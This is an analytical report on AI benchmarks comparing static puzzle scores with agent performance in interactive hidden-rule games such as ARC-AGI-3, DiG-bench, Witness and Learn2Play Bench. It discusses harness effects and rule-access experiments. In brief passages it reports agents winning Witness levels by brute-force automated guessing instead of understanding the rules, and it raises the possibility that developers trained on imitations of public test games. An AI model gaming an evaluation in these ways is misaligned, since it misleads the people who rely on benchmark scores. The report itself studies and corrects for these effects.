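*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks that are more alike than a puzzle and Tetris. In both, 33 models proposed research hypotheses in 40 scientific subfields. In the static version, the model received a fixed list of papers and wrote its proposal. In the active version, it received only the name of the subfield and could call a literature search tool up to ten times before writing a proposal in the same format. Three language models, two of which were among the 33 tested, scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and other qualities.

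Mo and colleagues' main analysis uses 28 models, nearly all open-weight. Models with better static scores gained more from searching for themselves, with a correlation of 0.69. The weakest quarter lost 0.18 points on average when they had to search, and the strongest quarter gained 0.76. Adding five closed Gemini models lowered the correlation to 0.57.

The figure of 0.69 is the correlation of the static score with the gain, not with the active score. Static and active scores correlate more strongly, at 0.90, and the active scores are about twice as widely spread. These two facts are enough to produce the correlation with gain. If one model scores a point higher than another on the static version, it will on average score almost two points higher on the active version, so its gain will be almost a point larger.

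The wider spread is still informative because the same judges scored both versions on the same scale. A static score would correctly predict which of two very different models does better with search, but would understate the difference between them.

Among the top models, static scores are again poor predictors of active scores. The correlation is just 0.02 among the seven open models with the best static scores. Their static scores range from 5.06 to 5.32, and their active scores from 5.49 to 6.33. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has the best static score but only the fourth-best active score. Differences of a few hundredths of a point on the static test may be mostly noise, in which case no method could have used them to predict the active ranking.

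Mo and colleagues also tested what the active version adds by giving each model a fixed reading list of the papers it had found by searching. Scores were only 0.08 points higher than with the original list, which was not a significant difference. The active version scored another 0.26 points higher, so most of the gain came from searching and working over several turns rather than from finding better papers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of choosing searches, having more turns and using the tool well.

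Writing scientific hypotheses depends heavily on knowledge, and language models judged the results, so the study can't directly support a claim about puzzles. But it shows that two versions of a task can correlate at 0.90 even when the static version fails to distinguish among the best models.

### The comparison that matters most

None of these studies correlates language-puzzle scores with success in hidden-rule environments. KORGym explains its rules, lmgame-Bench uses famous games, and the active task in AgentIdeaBench has no rule to discover. Published results for language puzzles and hidden-rule games are also hard to combine, because the best-known results for each are for different models. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled puzzles of LINGOLY-TOO, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 2026 olympiad problems. The main ARC-AGI-3 results are for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude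 Opus 4.6, and the main DiG-bench results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A study could fill this gap by running one set of models, with the same harness, on respelled language puzzles, several hidden-rule environments and a broad exam. About 30 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.50. Detecting the 0.15 from the worked example would take about 340 models, far more than the number of independently developed models that can play these games. A feasible study could therefore show whether puzzles predict success much better than a general test, but not whether they predict it slightly better.

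## The same test makers' static and interactive tests

Nobody has run that study, but the ARC Prize Foundation has tested many of the same models on its own static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025) and its own interactive hidden-rule games (ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026). Both tests use coloured grids and assume similar basic concepts, which makes them the nearest thing to a matched pair. None of the scores below comes from a language puzzle, however, and a model that does well on these visual tests could still do poorly on grammar.

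### One rule as a puzzle and as a game

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells wide and 30 high, in ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a very simple invented example, the first grids contain several black outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids are the same except that the closed outlines are filled with red. Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on average to solve one.

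The same rule could be the basis of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The agent sees a 64×64 grid with the outlines and a small blue square. It can press a few keys or click on a cell, but it doesn't know what these actions do. It tries them and finds that four keys move the square and that a closed outline turns red when the square enters it. When the last closed outline turns red, a new level appears, which gives the agent its first good evidence of what the goal was. In a later level, it might have to close a gap in an outline before the outline will turn red.

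ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The official test prompt told models little more than that they were playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

The games assume that the player understands objects, simple geometry (such as symmetry and inside versus outside), intuitive physics (such as gravity), and that some things act with a purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only games that at least two of them completed. The advertised human score of 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that the average person solves them all.

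### A quarter of the credit for twice the actions

The two tests also differ in scoring. A puzzle answer is right or wrong, however long the model thought about it. In ARC-AGI-3, the credit for a completed level depends on action efficiency:

credit = (human's actions ÷ agent's actions)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human figure earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes three times as many earns a ninth. The human figure is roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level. Thinking and using tools don't lower the score, and an agent can earn a small bonus by taking fewer actions than the human figure. The Foundation squared the ratio of human to agent actions because it wanted a heavier penalty for blind trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, an agent could take twice as many actions as a person and still get half the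 credit.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. If an agent completes only the first three levels and takes twice the human number of actions on each, it has completed 60% of the levels but scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10%, for the game.

### Why good puzzle solvers scored almost nothing

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, according to There's An AI For That, a site that collects benchmark scores. A month later it scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. Other leading models had similar gaps:

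| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.50% |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% on the puzzles in April but still scored below 1% on the games. A model can therefore solve three-quarters of the puzzles without coming close to mastering most of the games. The three models' order on the puzzles also differed from their order on the games, but all three scored so close to zero on the games that their order there means little.

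The gap could mean that the models were bad at discovering rules and goals, but the scoring formula, the grid format and the harness could each also have lowered the scores.

The scoring formula can explain only a small part of the gap. The Foundation stops an agent when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Removing the penalty for inefficiency could therefore multiply a score by at most 25, which would raise Gemini's 0.40% to 10%. Counting all levels equally as well could raise it to at most 25% for games with five levels, which is still far below 77%. Gemini would get 25% if it had completed the first level of every game and the second level of a quarter of them. The cut-off may have prevented it from completing a few more levels.

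Perception is harder to rule out. Each ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, compared with at most 900 in a puzzle grid, and a language model that receives the cells as numbers has to work out which ones belong to the same object. The Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception and format did not limit performance, because a better harness let Claude Opus 4.6 nearly master a game on which it had scored 0%. But that harness let the model run Python code on its record of past frames. Code can find objects and list the cells that changed, so the harness may have worked partly by making perception easier.

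Some direct evidence points to a perceptual problem. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, found that in one game the short animations between moves contained information the agent needed that was missing from the still grid at the end of each move. An agent that saw only the still grids might not have known what had happened, even if it reasoned perfectly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

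### Five games translated into text

Battleday and colleagues made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games to see how much of the difficulty came from the visual format. They kept the logic as close to the original as they could and withheld the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed every level.

Gemini was also about as efficient as people. It took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for humans, and a mean of 29, compared with 47. A model that takes 24 steps where a person takes 23 would score about 92% under ARC-AGI-3's formula. Gemini could evidently find hidden rules and goals of roughly this complexity.

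The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that perception accounts for the 99% missing from the official score. The five games came from the public set, which is easier than the semi-private one. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so replacing the grid with text can remove part of the difficulty. Unlike the official harness, the one in the experiment kept the full history of the game and preserved Gemini's reasoning from one move to the next. Battleday and colleagues also included runs in which the model could use tools to search its records.

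If Gemini 3.1 Pro also played the five original grid games in the harness it used for the text versions, the difference between the two sets of scores would show the effect of the translation alone.

### What an agent remembers between moves

Whether the harness saves a model's reasoning can matter a great deal in a game, but it doesn't matter in a static puzzle, which the model solves in one stretch of reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the agent keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. Suppose it works out on move 12 that it loses a life if it enters an open outline. If it doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again, and the squared penalty magnifies the effect of the extra actions on its score.

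GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how large the effect can be. In July 2026 it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains the model's reasoning and condenses long histories, which raised the score to 38.3%. "Tripled" fits a rise from the public score of 13.3%, so news reports that compared 38.3% with 7.8% were probably comparing results on different games. In one game where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels.

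A more elaborate harness raised the same model's public score to 95.4%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the figure somewhat. The model's weights were the same when it scored 13.3% and when it scored 95.4%, so no puzzle score could have predicted both results.

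We can't tell from this how much Gemini 3.1 Pro lost to its harness in March, because Sol was a newer model and may have been better able to use its saved reasoning. We can conclude at most that scoring explains little of the March gap, and that format and harness together may explain a lot of it, at least on the easier games.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The gap between the best puzzle and game scores closed quickly. Faisal's report on the ARC Prize results of December 4 gives the latest scores in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page confirms the higher scores for models released since October.

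| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Best score in another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case because the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with both harnesses. The second, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, retains reasoning and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's July harness did. Astra's best run with it also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model needed fewer calls. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

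Reasoning effort mattered much more in the standard harness than with the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra reached 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

Constantin also rightly criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models had different harnesses, but the title goes too far. In the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, so the model must have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning for the earlier jump to 30.2%. For example, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic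 notation and worked out equations for reflections.

### Did the puzzle scores fail, or were they early?

One reading of this history is that puzzle scores failed to predict game scores. In March, a model that scored 77% on the puzzles scored 0.4% on the games, and nothing in its puzzle score indicated that its game score would be so low.

The other reading is that puzzle scores rose first and game scores followed. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3 almost nine months later, in September 2026. At a 75% threshold, the delay was between six and seven months if results with the adapter count, and almost nine months in the standard harness. The Foundation claims more broadly in its launch announcement that its earlier tests "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs".

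The earlier rise in puzzle scores was not much use as a forecast, because the delay before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose was known only afterwards. Scores on school mathematics problems and on nearly every other test of language models also rose before scores on ARC-AGI-3. Someone predicting September's result in March would have needed a reason to expect a delay of about six months rather than three years, and the puzzle scores gave no basis for that.

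Scores from the autumn of 2026 allow a better check. ARC Prize lists nine models dated between October 7 and November 17 with results on both tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
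| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.88, mostly because the puzzles separate the top four models from the other five. Among the bottom five, the correlation is only 0.30. The top four are in the same order on both tests, but that order depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 is ahead of Fable 5.2 in the table, but in the standard harness GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%.

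Puzzle scores are still a poor predictor of how high a model will score on the games. Inkling 2 Small is less than ten points behind Gemini 4 Argon on the puzzles but 95 points behind on the games. The harness may explain some of the gap on the games, since GPT-6.2 and Argon got their scores with the adapter and the weaker models may not have had one. But Argon's 49.8% in the standard harness is more than eight times the best score in the lower group.

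The table also suggests that the relation between the tests has been fairly stable over time. Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have puzzle scores close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in February, and they also score only a few percent on the games, even though their developers had more than six months to study ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5, which scores 85.0% on the puzzles, also does poorly on the games. Models seem to start succeeding on the games when their puzzle scores are between 85% and 91%.

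A jump like this could occur if a game requires many correct inferences in a row. An agent that gets each inference right with probability 0.80 will get 20 in a row right about 1% of the time, compared with 67% for an agent with probability 0.98. Puzzle scores aren't the probability of getting each inference right, so the calculation only illustrates how a modest improvement on short problems could become a much larger one on long problems.

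The puzzle score at which the jump occurs also depends on the harness. Frieder entered the same open-weight model in both ARC competitions, each time in a harness built for the test, and it scored 87.2 on the puzzles and 75.6 on the games. One submission in each track used weights with extra reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a model in a good harness can do well on the games with a puzzle score below 90.

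So the puzzle scores contained information about the games, but nobody could have used it in March to predict how high a model would score on them, because the curve relating the two tests was unknown. Now that the curve is visible, a developer with a new model at 80% on ARC-AGI-2 could reasonably expect a low score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. The developer would still have no such curve for a different set of games.

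### One series, and everyone knew the test

Even for grids, this is only one pair of tests, so it can't separate the effect of interaction from other differences, such as the larger grids and the penalty for wasted actions. The series also gives little evidence about whether grid puzzles measure anything that a broad exam doesn't. The top four models in the autumn table are their developers' strongest, and several of the others are small or fast versions, so a broad exam might have divided them similarly.

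Developers could also have raised the later scores by studying the public games after the launch and training models on imitations of them. This is mostly not a concern for the March scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet described "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how best to test its models. Those discussions concerned the harness and are not evidence of training on similar games, but they show that at least one leading developer was paying close attention to the test.

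Astra's 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" could be a sign of such practice, since a player who has seen many similar games needs little thought for the next one. It could equally mean that Astra is very good at spotting rules. Astra scored much lower on the private Witness games, which suggests that its mastery of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over to every new game, though those games were run in a different harness.

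If developers did train on similar games, the apparent delay between the two tests partly measures how long they took to prepare. Puzzle scores can't be used to predict when a company will decide to do such training.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to invent new ideas. Anyone who thinks ARC-AGI-2 scores predict performance in new environments could test that claim by publishing a predicted rank and score for each model before the release. The best models will be hard to rank because their ARC-AGI-2 scores are now within a few points of each other.

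## Games that separate finding the rules from using them

An agent may score low on an ARC-AGI-3 game because it failed to work out the rules or because it knew them but planned badly. A rule-access experiment, in which the same model plays with and without the written rules, separates these two causes.

If giving a model the written rules makes little difference, premise 4 of the argument from puzzle scores, that reasoning limits success in new environments, is doubtful for that model. The experiment also bears on premise 3, that the environments require the reasoning that puzzles measure. If agents can win a game by trial and error, the written rules won't help them much. A large gain shows that knowing the rules matters, as premise 3 requires, although the agent may have lacked that knowledge because it explored badly.

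### Seventy games in short strings

Battleday and colleagues ran this experiment on DiG-bench, their set of 70 handmade text games. The player usually sees a single line of letters and symbols, so there is no picture to interpret. The instructions give the number of levels, lives and steps, but not the rules or what completes a level. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a "creative mode", a sandbox where steps don't count towards the level's limit.

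In P-21, the bridge-building game from the first section, a player who was told in writing that standing on a tilde (~) triples the bridge's length would avoid the trip to the sandbox and the lost attempt. The player would still have to come up with a short plan, which is to carry the tilde to the barrier and stand on it while using the *n* that builds the bridge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules described the mechanics and the winning condition but gave no strategy. Nearly all of its failures on these games therefore came from not knowing the rules. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels with the rules and two without. With the rules, it also almost stopped using creative mode.

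The three-stage model from the second section gives a rough estimate of the size of that problem. If Gemini can act on known rules in 69 of the 70 games, it must have found the evidence and inferred the rules in about 26% of them (18 ÷ 69). An agent that finds the evidence half the time, and then infers the rules from it half the time, would do about as well as one that always finds the evidence but infers the rules only a quarter of the time. Puzzle scores would be a good guide to the second agent's weakness, but they would miss the first agent's failures to find evidence, which are half of its problem.

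Battleday and colleagues counted a game as won if Gemini won it in any run, so a typical single run would probably win somewhat fewer than 18 games. They also did not control for the effect of simply adding text to the prompt, though a gain of 51 games is too large for that to explain.

Only Gemini received the rules. The best single model without them, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games, and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. We don't know why Opus 5 didn't win the other 20, but it most likely didn't find the rules, since an older model could use the rules of almost every game. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour of play. As with ARC-AGI-3, this shows that the games are solvable, but not that most people solve them.

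### A small model that fails with the rules in hand

In Witness, the set of path-drawing games, the answer depends on the model. Ning and colleagues ran 18 models on its 17 private games, five times each. The first five of each game's 20 levels introduce the rules on small grids, and the rest use larger grids where planning a valid path is harder. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did best, each solving only 24% of the levels.

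Which model leads depends on how many levels are counted. Fable 5 had the best score on the first five levels (36.4, by ARC-AGI-3's efficiency formula). GPT-6 Astra Pro had the best overall score across all 20 levels and finished 10 of its 85 runs, compared with 2 for Fable 5. Perhaps Fable 5 is better at finding rules and Astra Pro at using them, since the early levels depend more on finding rules and the later ones more on using them.

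The rule-access experiment used the eight public validation games, with five runs of the first five levels of each game. A "rule card" stated the winning condition, the mechanics and the direction each button moves. A control text of the same length also explained the buttons but otherwise gave only general advice, such as dropping a suspected rule as soon as an observation contradicts it. The difference in results between the two measures the value of knowing the game's rules.

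| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

With the card, Opus 5 completed all five levels in all 40 runs, up from 34 runs with the control text. Of its total gain of 37.8 points, 34.1 came from the rules themselves. GPT-6 Astra's results were nearly the same. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 1.0 point higher with the card than with the control text, well within the variation between its runs. It completed six of 40 runs with each text.

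So Opus 5 mainly needed to find the rules, while Qwen3.8-27B could make little use of them. Knowing the constraints isn't enough to solve a level, because the model still has to construct a path that satisfies all of them at once. The models ran with extended thinking switched off, which may have hurt the smaller model's planning more. Training on other Witness games also made Qwen3.8-27B better at using the rules. It then scored 20.2 with the control text and 47.7 with the card.

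A small gain from being given the rules is not evidence that a model finds them easily. Qwen3.8-27B completed five runs without the card and six with it. Dividing the first number by the second, as for Gemini, would put its chance of finding the rules at 5/6, higher than Opus 5's 30/40, which is absurd. The calculation fails because it assumes that finding the rules and using them are independent. The few games in which Qwen can plan a path probably also have the easiest rules. In the others, its planning fails whether or not it has found the rules.

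Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) found a similar result in Minesweeper in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*. A four-billion-parameter model won 26% of games when it was given the true rules. A version that started without them, wrote its own rules between games and trained on the outcomes won 54%. This is weak evidence about new environments because Minesweeper is familiar and the second version had far more practice, but it shows that a small model may gain little from a correct rulebook.

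Whether better rule inference raises a score depends on the environment as much as on the model. Gemini's 69 wins suggest that most DiG-bench games need only short plans once the player understands them. Witness grids need long plans, so better rule inference would help Opus 5 there but do little for Qwen3.8-27B until it planned better. In the comparisons so far, puzzle scores mostly separated strong models from weak ones and were less informative among strong models, even though rules are the main obstacle for those models. This is easier to explain if the scores partly reflect general capability, which includes planning.

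### Learning over repeated attempts

DiG-bench and Witness both measure how far an agent gets. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues also measured how much the agent improves with experience. They wrote 20 text games, many with rules that contradict common sense. In one, the player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch and not by working hard, so knowledge of real offices hinders the player.

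An agent attempts each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and can carry over what it has learned. Its "Max" is its best score in such a series of attempts, averaged over three series. Its learning gain is its average score in the last few attempts minus its average in the first few. An agent with a higher Max can have a smaller gain. For example, an agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 has a Max of 70 and a gain of 40, because its last two scores average 65 and its first two average 25. One that scores 65, 70, 70, 75 and 75 has a Max of 75 but a gain of only 7.5, because it started well.

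The two measures gave similar rankings of the eleven models that Li and colleagues ran in one harness, OpenCode (a rank correlation of 0.85). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Max score, 80.1, and a gain of 23.0. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, 25.2, and a Max score of 72.5. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the best performer isn't the best learner, but the gains have standard deviations of about four points, so the order of the top few by gain is uncertain.

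The improvement seems to come from experience. Opus 5's gain was −5.1 in a simpler harness that erased everything between attempts, and 11.4 when the harness kept full records of earlier attempts. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence of learning when models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Both results may be right, since the games are very different. A model that learns from five short text games may still fail to learn from a long campaign.

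In the records of play, Opus 5 sometimes failed to find the rules and sometimes failed to use rules it had found. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, it saw one combination fail, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", and stopped collecting evidence too early. It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when the maximum was 791. In Haunted Inn, it correctly noted that actors must not sleep next to scholars and that guests with lanterns must avoid the mirror room. But it gave each arriving guest any room that was safe at the time, which left nowhere for the last actor. On the next attempt it held rooms in reserve. A perfect score on a language puzzle would have required the care Opus 5 lacked in GemForge, but not the foresight it lacked in Haunted Inn.

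In half of the games, the characters or objects change between attempts while the rules stay the same. This tests whether the agent has learned a rule or only a list of moves that worked. In SynergyCorp, the player must please a series of bosses. By the tenth attempt, Opus 5 could tell from a boss's desk what that boss would like, and it got the maximum score of 137. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67 in the same situation. These changing games also have fixed versions that repeat exactly. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt on the fixed versions but by only 2.2 when the details changed, while Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively.

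Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The best student's Max, averaged across games, was 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform agents, but they chose the best student separately for each game, after seeing the scores, and compared these students with one agent's average over three runs. The average over all students was 43.6, below ten of the eleven models in OpenCode. Unlike the agents, the students couldn't write programs.

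The students varied their play more from one attempt to the next than the agents did. After a drop in score, they set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. This may mean that people explore more, but the difference in how often they set a new best could be due to chance, and the comparison included only the top three students in each game.

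### When a program does the searching

Li and colleagues got higher scores from the same models by changing the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's Max rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, its developer's own coding tool. Ning and colleagues examined a harness's contribution more precisely on Witness, whose standard harness doesn't let models run code. They also tried Prime Agent, a general-purpose harness in which the model can write and run programs, and then rescored the results to find out how the agents had won.

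| Model | Standard harness, no code | Prime Agent | Excluding levels won by automated guessing | Only moves the model worked out itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 59.9 | 37.2 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 48.0 | 42.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 26.6 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

Every model improved greatly with code. Some wins involved no understanding of the rule, because a program submitted paths until the game accepted one. The fourth column removes levels on which a program failed three or more times in a single run of code, and levels that a script completed without input from the model. The last column also removes every level for which code produced the winning moves. In both columns, an excluded level and all later levels in that run count as zero, so the last column greatly understates what the models can do alone. The standard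 harness scores measure unaided performance directly.

With code, Qwen3.8-27B scores almost as high as Opus 5 without code. A search program can turn a written rule into a path, which the small model couldn't do itself. So whether an environment requires the reasoning in premise 3 depends partly on the tools available. If agents may run programs, a game meant to test rule discovery can end up testing how well they write a search program, a skill that language puzzles don't measure.

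Even the display affects the ranking. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with the raw grid of numbers, Opus 5's score barely fell, but Kimi K3's dropped from 24.6 to 8.7 and Opus 4.8's from 22.8 to 11.0, which put Opus 4.8 ahead of Kimi K3.

Prime Agent also scored about 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it gave Opus 5 no advantage on DiG-bench's 20 hardest games (see the first section). Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on those games with agentic harnesses. Most of these were single runs, so a gain of two or three games could have gone unnoticed. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a program can list the possible paths on a Witness grid and try them. P-21 has no obvious list that includes "stand on the tilde while using the *n*", so the player has to think of that idea before testing it.

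Battleday and colleagues suggest that existing harnesses offer limited gains in discovery. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, found large gains with a more specialised harness, described earlier, in which the model writes a game's rules as a program and uses it to plan. The harness also stops a plan as soon as one of the program's predictions fails. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this harness, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code.

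Schema also helped on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 20.3 games over three runs with Schema, compared with 18.0 in a basic harness. At medium effort, it won 19.3 with Schema and 8.7 in the basic harness. Raising the effort from medium to maximum in the basic harness therefore about doubled the number of wins, while adding Schema at medium effort increased it slightly more.

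One of these games, P-3, resembles a language puzzle in which the solver picks the examples. The player submits strings of the letters *a* to *d*, learns whether each obeys a hidden rule, and then takes a quiz in which every mistake costs a life. On level 3, the agent's theories changed as follows:

| Theory | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The string ends in *a* | *ba* is rejected | Add that it must also start with *a* |
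| It starts and ends in *a* | *ac* is accepted | Try counting letters instead |
| It has more *a*'s than *b*'s | *baa* and *cad* are accepted, *abba* is rejected | Keep the theory |

The agent needed twelve queries and then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. Like the best questions to the speaker in the first section, each of the last three queries could have refuted the theory, and *baa* and *abba* also showed whether letter order mattered. In three runs at the same effort, the basic harness got stuck on levels 3, 4 and 5.

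Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested it with Opus 4.8 on ten long ARC-AGI-3 games. The full system scored 72.9%, and removing any one part lowered the score to between 52.4% and 62.3%. On one game level, an agent without the planning tool started with a program that reproduced all 252 of its earlier observations, yet it took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system. As in Haunted Inn, a good account of the rules wasn't enough to produce an efficient plan.

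The two DiG-bench results don't strictly contradict each other. Schema ran with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and only on public games, which harness designers can study. Nobody has reported Prime Agent's results with that model. But Schema's result is good evidence against the broader idea that harnesses can't help with discovery. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) guessed in August that AI would match humans on DiG-bench by mid-2027. Since the private games seem to be about as hard as the public ones, GPT-6 Astra in Schema may already be close to human performance.

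### Do hidden-rule tests agree with one another?

If puzzle scores predict success in new environments generally, a model that does well in one such environment should tend to do well in others. Witness and Learn2Play Bench have six models in common. Neither paper compares its scores with the other's, so the following calculation is original to this report and uses their published results.

| Model | Witness, first five levels | Learn2Play, Max in OpenCode |
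|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 (1st) | 74.5 (2nd) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 (2nd) | 76.2 (1st) |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 (3rd) | 68.5 (4th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 (4th) | 57.0 (5th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.1 (5th) | 54.2 (6th) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.9 (6th) | 72.5 (3rd) |

Five models differ by one place between the two rankings, and Qwen 3.8 Max differs by three. The squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(6³ − 6), or 0.6.

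Six models are far too few for a firm conclusion. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.6 runs from −0.4 to 0.95. Removing Qwen 3.8 Max alone raises the correlation to 0.9. Its last place on Witness is doubtful, because it is only 0.2 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and both models' scores vary by a point or more between runs. Swapping their ranks would raise the correlation to 0.77.

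The harnesses also differed, since OpenCode lets a model write programs and keep files and the Witness harness doesn't. Using the Learn2Play scores that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got in their developers' own harnesses changes the correlation to 0.71. Witness scoring also penalises wasted actions on the first encounter with a rule, while the Max score rewards the best of several attempts. Qwen 3.8 Max may simply start badly and learn fast, which would fit its large learning gain.

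Suppose nevertheless that the true correlation between two such tests is about 0.6, and that it comes from a single ability that affects both equally. Each test then correlates with that ability at √0.6, or about 0.77. A puzzle test that measured the ability perfectly would correlate with each environment at the same 0.77 and account for 60% of the variation between models. It could do better only if it shared something else with that environment. If the true correlation between the tests were 0.9, the limit would be 0.95.

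Moderate agreement would therefore make success in any single new environment hard to predict, from puzzles or anything else. An average over many environments would be easier to predict, as it was when psychologists replaced one simulated town with a series of small systems. Moderate agreement would also change what counts as a good result for puzzles. A puzzle test that correlated at 0.6 with Witness would predict Witness scores as well as Learn2Play Bench does, even though Learn2Play is itself a set of games with hidden rules.

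## Simulated laboratories and scientific inquiry

Designers of simulated laboratories have less freedom to invent rules than game designers do, because a laboratory with real chemistry rewards an agent for knowing chemistry. If an agent reports that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it may have measured this or remembered it. The two main remedies are to change the laws of nature in the simulation, or to keep the real laws and withhold the descriptions that would let an agent recognise them.

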